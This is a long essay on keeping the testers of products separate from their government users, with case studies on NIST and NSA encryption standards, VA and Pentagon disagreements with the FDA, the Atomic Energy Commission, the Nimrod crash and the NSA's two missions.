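NIST's staff told the experts that NIST had asked whether there was a back door, when it should have asked whether to standardize something that could have one. The committee concluded that NIST could take the NSA's advice but had to be able to judge and reject it. It recommended more in-house cryptographers, better records and more open competitions. Vint Cerf of Google, another of the seven experts, wrote that the NSA must have no "coercion or veto" over NIST.

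The experts praised NIST's candor, but they worked mostly from NIST's own account of events. The NSA did not attend their main meeting and was still reviewing its correspondence with NIST for release. Preneel said he had too little information to decide whether NIST had knowingly helped introduce a back door. The experts' review is better evidence about NIST's weak procedures than about any pressure the NSA applied.

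NIST finished new rules for writing encryption standards in March 2016, after two rounds of public comment. NIST says the rules incorporate the committee's recommendations. It had already told the experts that it would name the NSA as a contributor to any standard the agency had helped write, which it had not always done. The law still requires NIST to consult the NSA, but not to agree with it.

Some older standards still contain numbers that the NSA chose, including the starting values, or seeds, for a set of elliptic curves that protect much of the world's internet traffic. A public formula turned the seeds into curves. Felten worried that if the NSA knew of a rare weakness, it could have tried millions of seeds until one produced a weak curve. NIST could not say how many seeds the NSA had tried, but it replied that researchers still knew of no class of weak curves large enough for such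 a search to work. Preneel wrote that most experts believed the curves had no back door. Felten and Rivest wanted NIST to move away from them anyway, since new curves with a public origin would settle the question.

The bigger test of the reforms was choosing encryption that can withstand quantum computers, which could break both RSA and elliptic curves. NIST announced a public competition in 2016 and accepted 69 designs from researchers around the world, who then spent years attacking one another's entries. In 2022 a researcher broke one of the finalists, Rainbow, in a weekend on a laptop. That summer two other researchers broke SIKE, a design still under consideration, in about an hour on a single processor core. NIST chose its first four winners that July and published standards for three of them in 2024.

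The NSA did not submit a design. Rob Joyce, then its cybersecurity director, said in 2022 that the new standards would contain no back doors. The winning key-exchange method, now called ML-KEM, offers better assurance than his statement. It generates fresh random values for each public key where an older design might have used a fixed constant, so it has no equivalent of *P* and *Q* for anyone to rig.

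Daniel Bernstein, an American cryptographer who worked on several of the entries, doubts that the competition solved the problem. NIST still chose the criteria and picked the winners in private, and the NSA was free to advise it. In 2022 Bernstein sued NIST for records of its dealings with the NSA, and in 2023 he argued that NIST had miscalculated the security of ML-KEM's smallest version and so overstated it. Dustin Moody, who led the project at NIST, disagreed with the analysis and said the question had no scientifically certain answer.

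Defenders of the new standards also point out that the NSA has chosen the largest size of ML-KEM to protect classified systems. This is good evidence that the NSA knows of no weakness that a foreign government could find. It is weaker evidence against a back door that only the NSA could use, since that would not endanger the NSA's own secrets. The Defense Department, after all, was using Dual_EC before NIST standardized it.

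## What happens when the VA or the Pentagon disagrees with the FDA?

The NSA influenced civilian encryption standards before NIST issued them. In medicine, the government's main users often disagree with the certifier in public, sometimes after it has ruled. The FDA decides which drugs companies may sell. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national hospital system for about nine million veterans, decides which of those drugs to buy and when its doctors may prescribe them. The Defense Department makes similar choices for troops and also pays to develop products that few civilians need, such as treatments for nerve gas poisoning.

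A department has more freedom to reject a product the FDA has approved than to use one it hasn't. The VA can decline to buy an approved drug without asking the FDA. But according to the VA's description of its national list, a drug that legally needs FDA approval can be added only after it gets that approval. A department that wants a product sooner has to persuade the FDA or get Congress to change the law.

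### How the VA chooses drugs

GAO's *VA Drug Formulary* (2010) describes how the VA makes its national formulary, the list of drugs it covers. A review usually begins when the FDA approves a new drug. A clinician in the VA's pharmacy office reads the research and writes a monograph, a report on the drug's safety, effectiveness and cost. Hospital staff have two to four weeks to comment. The Medical Advisory Panel and a committee of the VA's regional pharmacy executives then vote, and if they disagree, the panel decides. Most members of both committees work for the VA, though the panel also has a voting member from the Defense Department.

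In 2008 and 2009, the committees considered 61 drugs and added 11 to the list. They left off some of the other 50 because a listed drug worked as well, and others because few veterans would need them, neither of which implies that the FDA was wrong to approve them. A VA doctor can still request an unlisted drug for a patient who needs it, and the hospital is supposed to answer within 96 hours, although GAO found that some requests took longer. The committees also attached restrictions or criteria for use to 25 of the 61 drugs. They could ban a drug outright by marking it "no buy", but in April 2010 no drug had that label.

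The VA finished 35 of the 61 second reviews within a year of FDA approval and another 17 within two years. The other nine took longer, and four of those took three to five years.

The VA has more reason to be careful than a weapons program office. It pays for the drug, and if the drug harms a patient, it usually pays for the treatment too. Its patients also tend to stay for years, so it can't leave later treatment to another health system. In the earlier arithmetic, this means the VA bears more of the loss from a bad product. But the VA also considers price, which the FDA does not when it approves a drug, so it may refuse a drug that works because it costs too much.

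### Aduhelm

In November 2020, the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the one favorable trial of Aduhelm, Biogen's antibody for Alzheimer's disease, could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no and one was uncertain. The FDA approved it anyway on June 7, 2021, through accelerated approval, which allows a company to show an effect on something that probably predicts a benefit instead of showing the benefit itself. Aduhelm removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. Biogen had about nine years to complete a trial confirming that this helped patients, according to U.S. Medicine, a publication for federal health workers.

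The VA's pharmacy office finished its own review, the *Aducanumab-avwa (ADUHELM) National Drug Monograph* (2021), in July. It covers the same two trials the FDA had considered, ENGAGE and EMERGE, which had identical designs. Biogen had stopped both in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. The main measure was an 18-point scale of memory, judgment and daily functioning, on which a higher score means worse dementia. The table shows how much the average patient's score rose over 78 weeks.

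| | ENGAGE | EMERGE |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 1.56 | 1.74 |
| Low dose | 1.38 | 1.47 |
| High dose | 1.59 | 1.35 |
| High dose compared with placebo | 0.03 worse | 0.39 better |
| Chance of a gap at least this large if the drug did nothing | 83% | 1.2% |

Patients on the high dose declined 22 percent less than those on placebo in EMERGE but slightly more than those on placebo in ENGAGE. Biogen had raised the dose for some patients partway through, and the drug looked better in both trials when the analysis included only patients who could have received the full course. But the analysts chose that group after the trials had ended, which makes a lucky result more likely, and even in that group the ENGAGE difference could have been due to chance.

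Even the favorable result was small. The monograph cites research suggesting that a change starts to matter at one point on the scale for patients with mild impairment and at two points for those with mild dementia. The comparison is harsh, because those thresholds apply to individual patients, and an average of 0.39 could include some people who benefited much more. The VA had firmer evidence of harm. Scans showed brain swelling or fluid in 35 percent of patients on the high dose, compared with 2.7 percent on placebo. About a quarter of the affected patients on the drug had symptoms. Small brain bleeds were also about three times as common.

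The monograph recommended against offering Aduhelm to anyone with Alzheimer's but allowed exceptions for "highly selected patients". A VA dementia specialist had to prescribe the drug, and the patient needed a recent brain scan, evidence of amyloid and a genetic test for a higher risk of swelling. The VA's drug safety center would follow each case in real time. On August 11, the VA confirmed that it would not list the drug, citing the risk of serious side effects and the lack of evidence that it helped patients think better (Reuters, *U.S. Veterans Health Administration turns down Biogen Alzheimer's drug*, 2021).

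Aduhelm cost $56,000 a year, so price is an obvious alternative explanation for the VA's decision. VA physicians estimated that covering the drug could cost more than $4 billion a year, or 40 percent of the VA's pharmacy budget, according to NeurologyLive. The VA said price was not the deciding factor, according to Pink Sheet's *VA's Aduhelm Restrictions*, and the published monograph does not discuss price.

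The VA's treatment of the next such drug partly supports that account. In March 2023 the VA agreed to cover Leqembi, another antibody that removes amyloid, for veterans who closely matched the patients in its trials. Leqembi's main trial found a difference of 0.45 points on the same scale, hardly more than EMERGE had, but it ran to completion and met its goal. Brain swelling was also less common, at about 13 percent. The VA therefore seems to have objected to Aduhelm's contradictory trials and side effects more than to the size of its benefit. But *VA to Cover New Drug for Early Stage Alzheimer's Disease* (2023) gives Leqembi's price as $26,500 a year, less than half of Aduhelm's, so cost may also have been a factor.

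The VA has stayed cautious about these drugs. Its *Donanemab-azbt (KISUNLA) Criteria for Use* (2025), which covers a third antibody, excludes many groups of patients, including those who take blood thinners other than aspirin.

Biogen gave up Aduhelm in early 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial before it could show whether the drug helped. The VA's refusal looks sensible given the evidence it had, but nobody can be certain it was right about the drug.

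### Avandia

In 2007 the VA restricted Avandia (rosiglitazone), a widely used drug for type 2 diabetes. The FDA had approved it in 1999 based on small, short studies designed mainly to show that it lowered blood sugar (Nissen 2013, *Rosiglitazone*). Steven Nissen, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, was one of the drug's leading critics. In May 2007 he and a colleague published a combined analysis of many trials, which found that the odds of a heart attack were 43 percent higher with Avandia than with other diabetes drugs or placebo, though the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 3 to 98 percent.

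The FDA issued a safety alert on May 21 and asked its advisers about the drug in July. Twenty of the 23 thought it increased heart risks, but 22 favored keeping it on the market, according to ABC News' *FDA Panel* (2007).

The VA removed Avandia from its formulary on October 4, after using its own patients' records to compare the drug with pioglitazone, the only other drug of the same type then available. *Ez-Minutes* (2007), a VA newsletter for pharmacists, said that several analyses, including this one, showed "a slight but consistently lower risk" of heart attack with pioglitazone. Doctors starting a patient on this type of drug now had to choose pioglitazone and file a special request for it. Patients already taking Avandia could continue if they and their doctors had discussed the risks.

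Six weeks later, the FDA seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. In a notice to consumers, the FDA (2007) said it did not have enough evidence that Avandia's risk of heart attack or death differed from that of some other diabetes pills. It strengthened the label's warning and left the drug on sale while the manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, ran a new study.

The two decisions were compatible because the agencies faced different choices. If the FDA banned Avandia, every patient in the country would lose it, including those it suited better than any other drug. The VA only had to choose between two similar drugs. If pioglitazone controlled blood sugar about as well, even weak evidence that it was safer for the heart was a good reason to prefer it.

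The FDA tightly restricted Avandia in 2010, then reversed itself in November 2013. The FDA (2015) explained that the data had not shown more heart attacks with Avandia than with metformin and sulfonylurea, the standard diabetes drugs. It lifted the last special restrictions in December 2015. The data undermined the alarm of 2007 but did not settle whether the VA had chosen correctly, because the VA had compared Avandia with pioglitazone.

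The VA's decision also had drawbacks for patients. *FDA Warning and Removal of Rosiglitazone From VA National Formulary* (2013) followed 95,539 veterans who were taking the drug in April 2007. By the end of June 2008, 86.7 percent had stopped. The rate at which patients stopped rose by 81 percent after the FDA's alert and by a further 51 percent after the VA's decision. Many got no replacement, and their A1C, a measure of average blood sugar over several months, rose by 0.46 percentage points, compared with 0.12 for patients who switched to another drug. The study had no comparison group unaffected by the announcements, so other changes in care could explain part of the rise. But it suggests that some veterans avoided a possible heart risk but had worse control of their diabetes as a result.

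### Patient records as a second check

Before approval, a company may test a drug on a few thousand carefully chosen people for a year or two. A rare side effect, or one that mainly harms people with several illnesses, may not show up until much later. The VA can look for such effects because it has records of the prescriptions, diagnoses, hospital stays and deaths of millions of patients, who often stay in its care for life.

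The VA's Center for Medication Safety does most of the department's monitoring of drug side effects. *Lessons from the Department of Veterans Affairs Active Surveillance Activities*, a presentation by Cunningham and Good (2011), explains the method. The center links each patient's records, identifies who took a drug, and counts how many of them later had the suspected side effect. It compares that rate with the rate among patients on another drug, adjusting where it can for differences such as age and other illnesses. If a quick analysis finds a possible problem, a fuller study follows.

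The later, more detailed analysis of Avandia did not support a risk as high as Nissen's estimate, but it still found pioglitazone slightly safer, particularly for patients who took the drugs with insulin or as a third treatment. The records gave the VA reason to prefer pioglitazone and to think that the first reports had overstated Avandia's danger.

The center also checks whether its advice works. Glyburide, another diabetes drug, can cause dangerously low blood sugar in older people with poor kidney function. The VA identified such patients and recommended switching them to a similar drug, glipizide. Among those with the worst kidney function, the rate of severe episodes fell from 0.169 to 0.039 per 1,000 patient-days, which is unlikely to be chance. Across all the patients, the drop was smaller, from 0.093 to 0.070, and could have been chance. Average blood sugar hardly changed.

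These records can't replace trials. Doctors choose who gets a drug, so the patients on it may be sicker or healthier than other patients in ways the records don't show. About 92 percent of veterans at the time were men, which makes the results a poor guide to how a drug affects women. The VA also learns least about the drugs it restricts most. It kept nearly all of its patients off Aduhelm, so it could collect little evidence that might have changed its decision.

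The center is also not independent of the people who choose the drugs, because the VA's pharmacy office funds it. But a separate agency can use the center's findings. The FDA, the VA and the Defense Department signed a cooperation agreement in 2008, and the VA has contributed to the FDA's Sentinel program, which searches health records for side effects.

### The Gulf War waiver

In 1990 the Pentagon wanted to give troops two products that the FDA had not approved for protection against chemical or biological weapons. Iraq had invaded Kuwait that August, and American commanders expected it to use such weapons against their troops. The military had a vaccine against botulinum toxin and tablets of pyridostigmine, which could make the standard antidotes work better against soman, a nerve gas. The FDA had approved pyridostigmine decades earlier for a muscle disease, but it considered both products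 experimental for protecting soldiers. Researchers could not ethically expose volunteers to nerve gas to find out whether the tablets worked.

The law generally required doctors to get informed consent from anyone receiving an experimental drug, except where this was "not feasible". In October 1990, the Pentagon asked the FDA to apply that exception to combat, arguing that a soldier who refused protection could endanger the rest of the unit. On December 21, the FDA issued a rule that let its commissioner waive consent for a particular product in a particular military operation, and it soon granted waivers for both products.

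An anonymous soldier sued in January 1991. A federal judge dismissed the case that month, and an appeals court upheld the rule in July, after the war had ended.

The FDA had kept the formal decision, so the Pentagon needed its agreement for each product and had to accept conditions, such as giving troops written information and keeping records. But the FDA could not easily enforce those conditions in a war zone. The Pentagon estimated that about 250,000 troops took pyridostigmine. Many never received the information or had their doses recorded. Commanders made the botulinum vaccine voluntary in practice, which weakens the claim that asking for consent was not feasible. In 1997 the FDA told the Pentagon that it had violated several of the conditions.

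Many veterans later developed lasting fatigue, pain and memory problems. A federal advisory committee concluded in 2008 that pyridostigmine was one likely cause, but reviews by the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, had found the evidence insufficient. Researchers could not easily settle the question because records were missing and they had to rely on veterans' memories of what they had taken.

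Congress made the waiver harder to get in October 1998, when it passed a law allowing only the president to waive consent for troops receiving an experimental drug in a military operation. The FDA withdrew its 1990 rule the next year. In 2003 it approved pyridostigmine as a pretreatment for soman, relying on animal studies to show that the drug worked.

### The anthrax vaccine

The Pentagon's next dispute over consent was about the anthrax vaccine, which the government had licensed in 1970, mainly for people who might catch the disease from animal hair or hides. In 1998 the military began requiring troops to take it to protect them against anthrax used as a weapon, which they would probably inhale. Hundreds refused, and some were court-martialed or left the service.

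Their lawyers argued that the license did not cover inhaled anthrax. The main trial, run at textile mills in the 1950s with an earlier version of the vaccine, showed good protection overall, but most of the infections were in the skin. Only five people at the mills caught anthrax by inhaling it. None of them had received the vaccine, but five cases were too few to prove much, as an expert panel had told the FDA. In 1985 the FDA published a proposal that classified the vaccine as safe and effective but reported the panel's doubt. The agency then left the proposal unfinished for 18 years.

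Six anonymous plaintiffs sued in 2003. On December 22, Judge Emmet Sullivan ruled that the vaccine was experimental when used against inhaled anthrax, so the military could not require it without consent or a presidential waiver. Eight days later, the FDA issued a final order declaring the vaccine effective regardless of how a person was exposed. Sullivan lifted most of his ban in January 2004. That October, he threw out the FDA's order because the agency had not given the public a proper chance to comment, and stopped compulsory vaccination again.

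The Pentagon then turned to a new power called emergency use authorization, which lets the FDA allow an unapproved product, or a new use of an approved one, during an emergency. The FDA issued its first such authorization in January 2005, for the anthrax vaccine, on the condition that troops could refuse the vaccine without punishment. The agency also took public comments on its earlier conclusion and reissued that conclusion in December 2005. In October 2006, the Pentagon announced that it would again require vaccination for troops at higher risk. An appeals court upheld the FDA's conclusion in 2009.

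The FDA's sudden speed in December 2003 makes it look as if the agency was helping the Pentagon out of a legal problem, but its scientific conclusion was not necessarily wrong. In 2002 the Institute of Medicine had also concluded, partly from animal studies, that the vaccine protected people against inhaled anthrax. But the FDA had let the military vaccinate troops for years without finishing its own review. The agency completed the review and heard objections only after a lawsuit forced it to, much as lawsuits had forced action on the spotted owl.

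### The 2017 dispute and Public Law 115-92

Emergency authorization did not cover most battlefield injuries, including those from bullets and roadside bombs. The Secretary of Defense could start the process only for an actual or threatened attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Military doctors were especially frustrated about plasma, the liquid part of blood, which helps stop bleeding. Hospitals usually store it frozen and must thaw it before use, so a medic on foot can't carry it. Freeze-dried plasma is a powder that doesn't need a freezer, and a medic can mix it with water in minutes. The French military had made it for years, but no company had an FDA license to sell it in the United States. Some American special operations teams carried the French product under the FDA's rules for experimental treatments, which required extra paperwork and oversight.

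In the fall of 2017, negotiators on the annual defense bill agreed to let the Pentagon authorize unapproved medical products for troops in emergencies, which would have made the user the certifier. Supporters thought the FDA was applying peacetime caution to soldiers who could bleed to death before reaching a hospital. The lawmakers who oversaw the FDA objected that the Pentagon lacked the agency's expertise and that troops deserved the same protection from unsafe products as civilians. The Gulf War waiver gave them reason to worry about the military making such decisions alone.

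Congress settled the dispute with a separate bill. The House took it up on November 15, according to the Congressional Record (2017), and President Trump signed it on December 12. Medtech Insight's *FDA Authorizes Emergency Use Of Devices In War Time* described the law as ending a "turf battle" between the two agencies.

Congress' *Public Law 115-92* (2017) extends emergency authorization to products for use against "agents of war" that pose an imminent and specific threat to the lives of American troops. The process still involves two departments, as the Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Use Authorization and FDA's Related Authorities* explains. The Secretary of Defense, whose department knows more about military danger than the FDA does, determines that a military emergency exists or could well occur. The Secretary of Health and Human Services, acting through the FDA, then decides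 whether to authorize the product. The FDA has to find that the product may be effective, that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks, and that no adequate approved alternative is available.

In return, the military got more of the FDA's attention. The law requires the two agencies to work more closely on the Pentagon's priority medical products for emergencies, according to USAMRDC's *Public Law (PL) 115-92*, a summary by the Army's medical research command. In January 2018, the agencies began a program to speed up work on those products. The FDA promised to treat the most urgent ones much like its "breakthrough" therapies, for which senior staff advise developers early and often.

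On July 10, 2018, less than seven months after the law took effect, the FDA authorized the French freeze-dried plasma for American military use, but only in emergencies when ordinary plasma was unavailable or impractical. Kelly (2018) suggested in *Public Law 115-92* that this might not have been possible a year earlier. Unlike a license, an emergency authorization depends on the official emergency continuing.

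Plasma was a fairly easy test of the compromise because the French had years of experience with their product and doctors already knew what plasma does. The authorization shows that the FDA could move quickly for the military without giving up its authority to decide. It reveals less about how the FDA would respond if the Pentagon pressed hard for a product with weak evidence. The compromise also did not satisfy everyone who wanted faster development. Kelly (2023) credited the law with improving relations between the agencies but argued that their cooperation "must develop further" to produce approved products for troops.

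### Testing medical AI

The VA and the FDA have also planned to test products together. On October 30, 2024, Shereef Elnahal, then head of the VA's health system, announced a joint laboratory for medical AI. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported that the laboratory would test tools for private companies as well as federal agencies. Developers would try their products on VA data kept apart from the VA's working systems, so a faulty tool could not affect patients. Robert Califf, the FDA commissioner, said the laboratory would help develop ways to measure the safety and performance of AI products, according to Government Executive (2024).

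The agencies had signed an agreement but still had to work out the details, which Elnahal expected to take about six months. That would have put the launch in the spring of 2025, after a change of president. In November, the law firm Akin Gump noted in *FDA and Department of Veteran Affairs Set to Launch Virtual Lab* (2024) that the project depended on the incoming Trump administration's plans. These accounts describe only what was intended, so they don't show how well a shared laboratory works.

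The design was attractive because the VA had realistic data and doctors who would use the tools, while the FDA knew how to judge medical evidence. But the VA would have hosted tests of products it might want to buy, so the laboratory would have needed rules about who chose the tests and who could publish the results.

The FDA has no role in reviewing many AI tools. It reviews software that counts as a medical device, such as a program that looks for tumors in scans. A 2016 law excludes from that category software for administrative work and some programs that advise doctors. A tool that drafts a doctor's notes usually falls outside the FDA's review, even though a mistake in the notes could affect a patient's treatment.

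The VA then has to check the tool itself. In April 2025, the White House budget office gave federal agencies a year to adopt minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, which includes many medical uses. An agency has to test such a tool before deploying it, assess its likely effects and keep monitoring it, though the agency's own chief AI officer can waive a requirement. When the FDA makes no decision on a tool, the VA may therefore be both its tester and its user.

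### Developers run the trials

The FDA is a weaker model for separating the tester from the user than it first appears, because it relies mainly on developers' own trials. It can comment on trial plans, inspect trial sites, and reanalyze each patient's data. The Pentagon's weapons test office has more control over testing but lacks the FDA's power to veto a product afterward.

A user who disagrees with the FDA often still has to rely on the developer's evidence. The VA was separate enough to reach its own conclusion about Aduhelm and refuse the drug, but it had no trial of its own to compare with Biogen's. The sources listed in its monograph include a Biogen presentation and a briefing document that Biogen and the FDA had prepared together. A House investigation later criticized how closely the FDA's staff had worked with Biogen, including on that document.

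Avandia shows what can go wrong when the developer holds the data. In 2012, GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty to withholding some of the drug's safety data from the FDA. The FDA's reversal a year later depended on another of the company's trials. Patients and doctors in that trial knew who was taking Avandia, so their expectations could have affected which problems they reported. The FDA had researchers at Duke University reexamine the records, and they found no serious heart risk, according to AJMC's *FDA Mea Culpa Part of a Cautionary Tale*. But they warned that the trial's design could have affected its results, and reexamining the records could not correct for that.

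Medicine has another safeguard, many independent buyers, that is often missing elsewhere in government. U.S. Medicine noted that the VA was joining several other major health organizations in declining to cover Aduhelm. European regulators also refused to approve it, and Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, mostly limited coverage to patients in trials. Each could read the published results and reach its own decision. A new fighter jet or cipher machine may have only one main buyer, which can also classify the test results.

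## What happens when one agency both tests and uses?

Unlike the FDA, the US Atomic Energy Commission had to decide whether its own products were safe. It made material for nuclear weapons, ran its own reactors, promoted nuclear power and decided whether private companies' reactors were safe enough to operate. Congress broke it up in 1974. Britain's Ministry of Defence also approved its own aircraft. After one caught fire in 2006, it created a regulator inside the ministry. The NSA, by contrast, joined its spying and defensive arms more closely after a presidential panel advised splitting them.

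### The Atomic Energy Commission

A 1954 law made a private nuclear industry an urgent national goal and required the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage that industry and to protect the public from it. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946* (Walker, 2000), an official history, calls these duties "in many respects inseparable and incompatible".

The conflict became public in 1956. That January, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor that produces more fuel than it burns, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The commission's panel of outside experts reported that too little was known to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. In June the chairman, Lewis Strauss, let slip to Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking, although the commission had not decided whether to allow construction.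 The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, revealed the experts' doubts. The commission refused to give the experts' report to Michigan's governor, and offered it to its oversight committee in Congress only on condition of secrecy.

In August the commission granted a "conditional" permit by three votes to one, with Murray opposed. Harold Vance, who voted for it, admitted that the commission would not ordinarily issue a permit without reasonable assurance of safety, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program". The commission could still refuse an operating license later, and the Supreme Court upheld this two-step approach in 1961. The reactor eventually ran, but in October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked its coolant and some of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt.

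Congress considered splitting the commission as early as 1956. The oversight committee's staff advised against it, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would have trouble recruiting qualified people. Congress left the chain of command unchanged, but a 1957 law required the commission to publish the experts' reports and hold a public hearing on every reactor application.

The next big dispute was about emergency cooling. By the late 1960s reactors had grown so large that, if a pipe broke and the backup cooling failed, the melting fuel might escape the containment building. Safety now depended on the backup system, which engineers had hardly tested. The commission had planned a reactor in Idaho to test it, but the commission diverted money from that project and other safety research to breeder reactors.

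In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran small preliminary tests. They heated a mock reactor core electrically, let the cooling water escape and injected emergency water. Steam pressure blocked the flow, and about 90 percent of the emergency water ran out through the break without reaching the core. The results cast doubt on the calculations engineers had used to predict that emergency cooling would work. They didn't prove that real systems would fail, because the mock core was only nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and its water channels were different.

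The commission tried to keep the results from the public and even from its oversight committee. At the time, it was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor, and utilities wanted faster licensing. It issued interim cooling rules in June 1971, before its own task force had finished studying the problem. Public hearings later took 135 days and led to what Walker calls small but important revisions.

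Walker does not think the commission neglected safety. Its staff imposed requirements that the industry opposed, and in 1968 most plants released less than 3 percent of the radioactivity they could legally put into water. He argues that the commissioners considered safety as important as growth but less immediate. A new reactor was visible progress, while an unresolved safety question was a matter of judgment that they could expect science to answer later. This explanation is close to Biber's prediction that an agency will neglect the goal that is harder to measure.

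### What the 1974 split changed

President Ford signed the law abolishing the commission on October 11, 1974. Its two successors opened the following January (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over civilian licensing. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over reactor development and the weapons program, and became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. Critics of nuclear power had wanted the split to end the conflict of interest. The Nixon administration, facing an oil crisis, had also hoped the split would speed up licensing.

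The regulators had only a small share of the old agency's staff, facilities and money. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) counted 1,400 regulatory staff out of 7,439. The regulators' one laboratory was worth $1.7 million, while all the agency's technical facilities were worth $9.7 billion. Regulation's share of the money for civilian reactor development and regulation rose from 3.8 percent in 1969 to 14 percent in 1974. An office on the development side managed reactor safety research.

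The administration's bill would have made the new regulator rely on the development agency's researchers or outside contractors. The committee thought this would leave the separation incomplete, so it added a research office within the regulator and guaranteed it access to the development agency's information and laboratories. The White House budget office expected the operating budget for regulation to rise from $54.4 million to $125.4 million in a year, with much of the increase going to safety and research.

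Walker thinks the NRC's safety judgments were harder to override than its predecessor's, because no promoter of nuclear power had authority over it. But an independent regulator can still overlook a danger. In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread the signs and turned down the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. The NRC, like the old commission, had worried mainly about large pipe breaks and paid much less attention to small failures that operators could make worse.

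Congress also left part of the old arrangement in place. The NRC could license certain demonstration reactors and waste storage facilities, but not the development agency's noncommercial nuclear work, which an official inside that agency was supposed to inspect. *Regulating Government*, a 2001 paper by Davies and Probst, calls the Energy Department's nuclear sites the country's worst hazardous waste problems. The comparison with civilian plants is unfair in some ways, since weapons factories handled dirtier materials in greater secrecy and much of the waste was older than the split, but the record still gives little support for letting an agency inspect itself.

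The Energy Department has recently extended its approval authority to more private reactor designs. According to NPR (2025), its Reactor Pilot Program aimed to have at least three test reactors running by July 4, 2026, with the NRC only consulting. NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* reports that the department rewrote its safety rules for the program and shared them with the companies involved, but the public did not know of them until reporters obtained copies. The department argues that its process is fundamentally similar to the NRC's and lets developers build prototypes sooner. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives by Department of Energy* calls the changes "a massive experiment in the deregulation" of untested designs.

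The department cannot approve an ordinary commercial power plant, because its authority covers only reactors built under contract with it and on its account (Orrick, *Proposed NRC Rule Leverages DOE and DOW Authorizations for More Efficient Licensing* (2026)). But under a rule the NRC finalized in October 2026, companies may support a commercial application with data from Energy or Defense Department demonstrations, as long as they identify any differences in design, site or hazards and still meet the NRC's requirements (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor* (2026)). The NRC still makes the decision, but like the FDA, it may have to rely on evidence from those who want the product approved.

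### Nimrod

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force surveillance plane, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in midair. All 14 people aboard died. The Ministry of Defence asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation lawyer, to investigate, and published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, in October 2009.

Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot air pipe in a compartment with no fire protection. Engineers had created the danger over decades by adding equipment to an old design. The ministry had a good chance to discover it between 2001 and 2005, when it commissioned a Nimrod safety case, a set of documents that should identify every serious hazard and show that it is under control.

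The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the safety case, and the ministry's Nimrod project team had to accept it. The nominally independent adviser was QinetiQ, a company formed from the ministry's own laboratories, which the ministry still partly owned. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left about 40 percent of the hazards unresolved without making this clear to the ministry. QinetiQ endorsed the work without examining it properly, and the project team gave the task to someone too inexperienced to notice the problems. All three assumed the plane was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

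The review also blamed the ministry's leaders. Years of cuts and reorganization had distracted the people responsible for airworthiness, and officers had learned that controlling costs led to promotion. The ministry was slow to accept bad news from outsiders. In May 2008 a coroner found that the Nimrod fleet had never been airworthy and urged the ministry to ground it. The ministry kept the planes flying, although it had already stopped refueling them in the air.

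Haddon-Cave recommended a single regulator for the airworthiness of all military aircraft, reporting to one of the ministry's most senior civil servants. The ministry largely agreed, and the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) opened on April 1, 2010, according to the MAA External Audit Panel. In *Nimrod Review*, a statement issued in December 2009, Haddon-Cave welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations. They included making named "duty holders" responsible for the safety of the aircraft under their command.

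The MAA is independent of the squadrons that fly the aircraft and the teams that buy them, but not of the ministry. It has been part of the ministry's Defence Safety Authority since 2015, and both the regulator and the armed forces answer to the Defence Secretary. The ministry funds it, and serving officers hold many of its posts. *The Military Aviation Authority*, a critic's web page, says that most of the staff come from the air force or consulting firms, and that few are civilian specialists. Staff who hope to return to the air force have a career incentive to be lenient with it.

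The MAA writes the safety rules, audits compliance and certifies the design of new aircraft. The armed forces kept control of the final step, the formal release of an aircraft type for service flying, although Haddon-Cave had wanted the regulator to control it. The MAA also lacks the legal protection that the Pentagon's weapons test office has. The MAA's authority comes from the Defence Secretary rather than an act of Parliament, so a future minister could weaken it without new legislation.

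The Military Aviation Authority gave responsibility for airworthiness to people whose careers no longer depended on a particular aircraft's budget. Fatal crashes are too rare, and depend on too many other things, for accident figures to show how much the authority has helped. QinetiQ's failure also shows that an adviser can be independent in name only. It was the ministry's separate adviser for the Nimrod, but it worked for the project team and did not do the checking.

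### The NSA's two missions

For decades the NSA had separate directorates, under one director, for spying on foreign networks and for protecting the US government's most sensitive systems. In August 2013, after the Snowden leaks, President Obama appointed five outside experts to review American surveillance. Their report that December, *Liberty and Security in a Changing World*, recommended moving the defensive directorate into a separate agency within the Defense Department.

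The experts worried most about a conflict of interest. NSA hackers who find a way into a product may not want anyone to fix it, even if Americans use the product too. The experts also thought the agency would tend to favor offense in internal disputes, because a successful break-in produces intelligence that senior officials can read, while successful defense means that nothing happens. They added that companies and academics, who had little trust left after the revelations about Dual_EC, would cooperate more readily with a purely defensive agency.

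Obama did not adopt the recommendation. In February 2016 the NSA's director, Admiral Michael Rogers, instead announced a merger of the spying and defensive directorates into a single Directorate of Operations. He had complained that the agency had built "walls of granite" between them. In October 2019 his successor, General Paul Nakasone, opened a Cybersecurity Directorate, which again gave defense its own leader and a more public role. But the new directorate was designed to combine defensive work with foreign intelligence, and its head still reported to the NSA director, who oversees the spying and also leads US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force.

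The NSA argues that people who attack systems are better at defending them because they know which attacks work. Analysts who spy on foreign hackers may also see an attack coming before the victim does. Attack and defense need the same scarce mathematicians and programmers, and two separate agencies would have to compete for them.

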